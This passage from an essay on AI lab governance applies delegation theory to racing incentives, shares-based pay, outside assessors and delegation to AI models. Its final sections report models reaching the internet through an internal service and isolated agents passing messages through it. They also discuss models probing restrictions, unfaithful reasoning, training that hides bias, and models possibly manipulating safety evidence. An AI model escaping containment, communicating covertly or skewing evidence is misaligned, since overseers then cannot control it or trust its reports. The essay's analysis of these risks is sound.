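The argument also becomes dangerous when every company uses it. If each of five companies adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its addition small, yet together they add about 10 points. Requiring approval from the board and the Trust helps only if their members are willing to reject a case that sounds reasonable to people inside the company.

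Joint action changes the calculation by lowering q. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a responsible third party sign off on the most important decisions, partly to assure each lab that the others are behaving responsibly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, supports slowing development through collective action among labs and government measures that change labs' incentives. Williams and Freund conclude that if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. A company that used the racing argument to justify its own releases would have a much weaker case if it opposed rules for everyone.

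### If nobody knows the bias, or shares create it

The standard model requires the agent's bias to be known, but nobody knows the bias of an AI company's chief executive, who may sincerely believe that releasing an AI model is good for the world. The biases of safety staff are also hard to judge, and the people in those jobs change. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including the heads of ethics and of safety systems. If the more cautious people tend to leave, decisions will become bolder even if the staff's written powers stay the same.

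The theory also excludes payments that depend on the decision, but AI companies pay many employees partly in shares. An employee with 10 million dollars in shares gains 500,000 dollars if a release raises the company's value by 5 per cent. If the release causes a disaster, that employee loses at most 10 million dollars, however many people it harms. The shares give staff a reason to avoid scandals and lawsuits, but not to take full account of the largest harms. Commercial pressure affects the whole company in the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI was taking on the expense of this monitoring while preparing to sell shares to the public.

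Companies can reduce these biases more easily in outside reviewers than in their own leaders. Under Anthropic's policy, an organisation that reviews a Risk Report must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work must have no close personal ties to Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a scheme, begun in November 2026, that places assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. The scheme has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

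These assessors supply evidence that executives can't easily distort, so they are most useful if they don't share the executives' bias. They cannot stop a release, but their findings would have more effect if a critical report automatically halted the next stage until the board had answered it. This rule would leave the decision with the company but make the advice harder to ignore.

### Delegating to the AI systems themselves

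AI companies also delegate work to their own models, though the theory's assumptions fit this case less well. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann et al., 2025) proposes that a person deciding which problems to hand to an AI system should weigh how well the system's values match their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are available to it (its "reach").

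In the standard example, suppose an engineer's own decisions miss the right action with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives an expected loss of 0.04. An AI system that knows the right action but has a bias of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, so the engineer should delegate. Now suppose the system gains access to the internet, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident with a loss of 100. That raises the expected loss from delegation to 0.11, so the engineer should no longer delegate on these terms. The engineer could keep most of the benefit by restricting the system's access instead of doing the work alone.

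OpenAI's November rules, as 日本時事新聞 describes them, apply the ally principle to AI models by giving a model more freedom when there is more evidence that it shares the company's aims. During research, when the company knows least about a model's aims, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The model must then pass alignment tests before employees can use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk.

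But a delegation set works only if the principal can block forbidden actions. In July, OpenAI's models reached the internet through an internal service for storing software components, and agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the same service to exchange messages. Their designers had not anticipated these actions. A human manager with a budget cap rarely discovers a new way to spend money, but a capable model may search for gaps in its restrictions as part of doing its task. The principal then has to design for actions nobody has listed, which is why OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its containment.

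Supervisors also struggle to see what the models do. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematical problem, too many for people to check each step. The company monitors the reasoning that models write out as they work, but research cited by Fortune, including some by Anthropic, shows that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Using another AI system as a monitor helps less if it shares the first one's bias, just as a second expert adds little if biased in the same direction as the first.

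A company can change its models' aims through training, whereas headquarters can't do this to a factory manager. But training may remove the signs of a bias and leave the bias itself. Barez makes this point about the shelved OpenAI model, arguing that teaching a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause. If a company then gave the model more freedom because its scores had improved, it would be relying on tests that its own training had made unreliable.

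AI systems may also come to do much of the research behind safety assessments. The chief executive would then depend on staff whose evidence came partly from the system they were judging. Anthropic recommends that, once models can greatly accelerate AI research, developers examine whether an AI system could have manipulated the key evidence. Until a company can answer that question, the models' own assessments are a poor basis for giving them more freedom, although a model's warning about its own risks still deserves attention.
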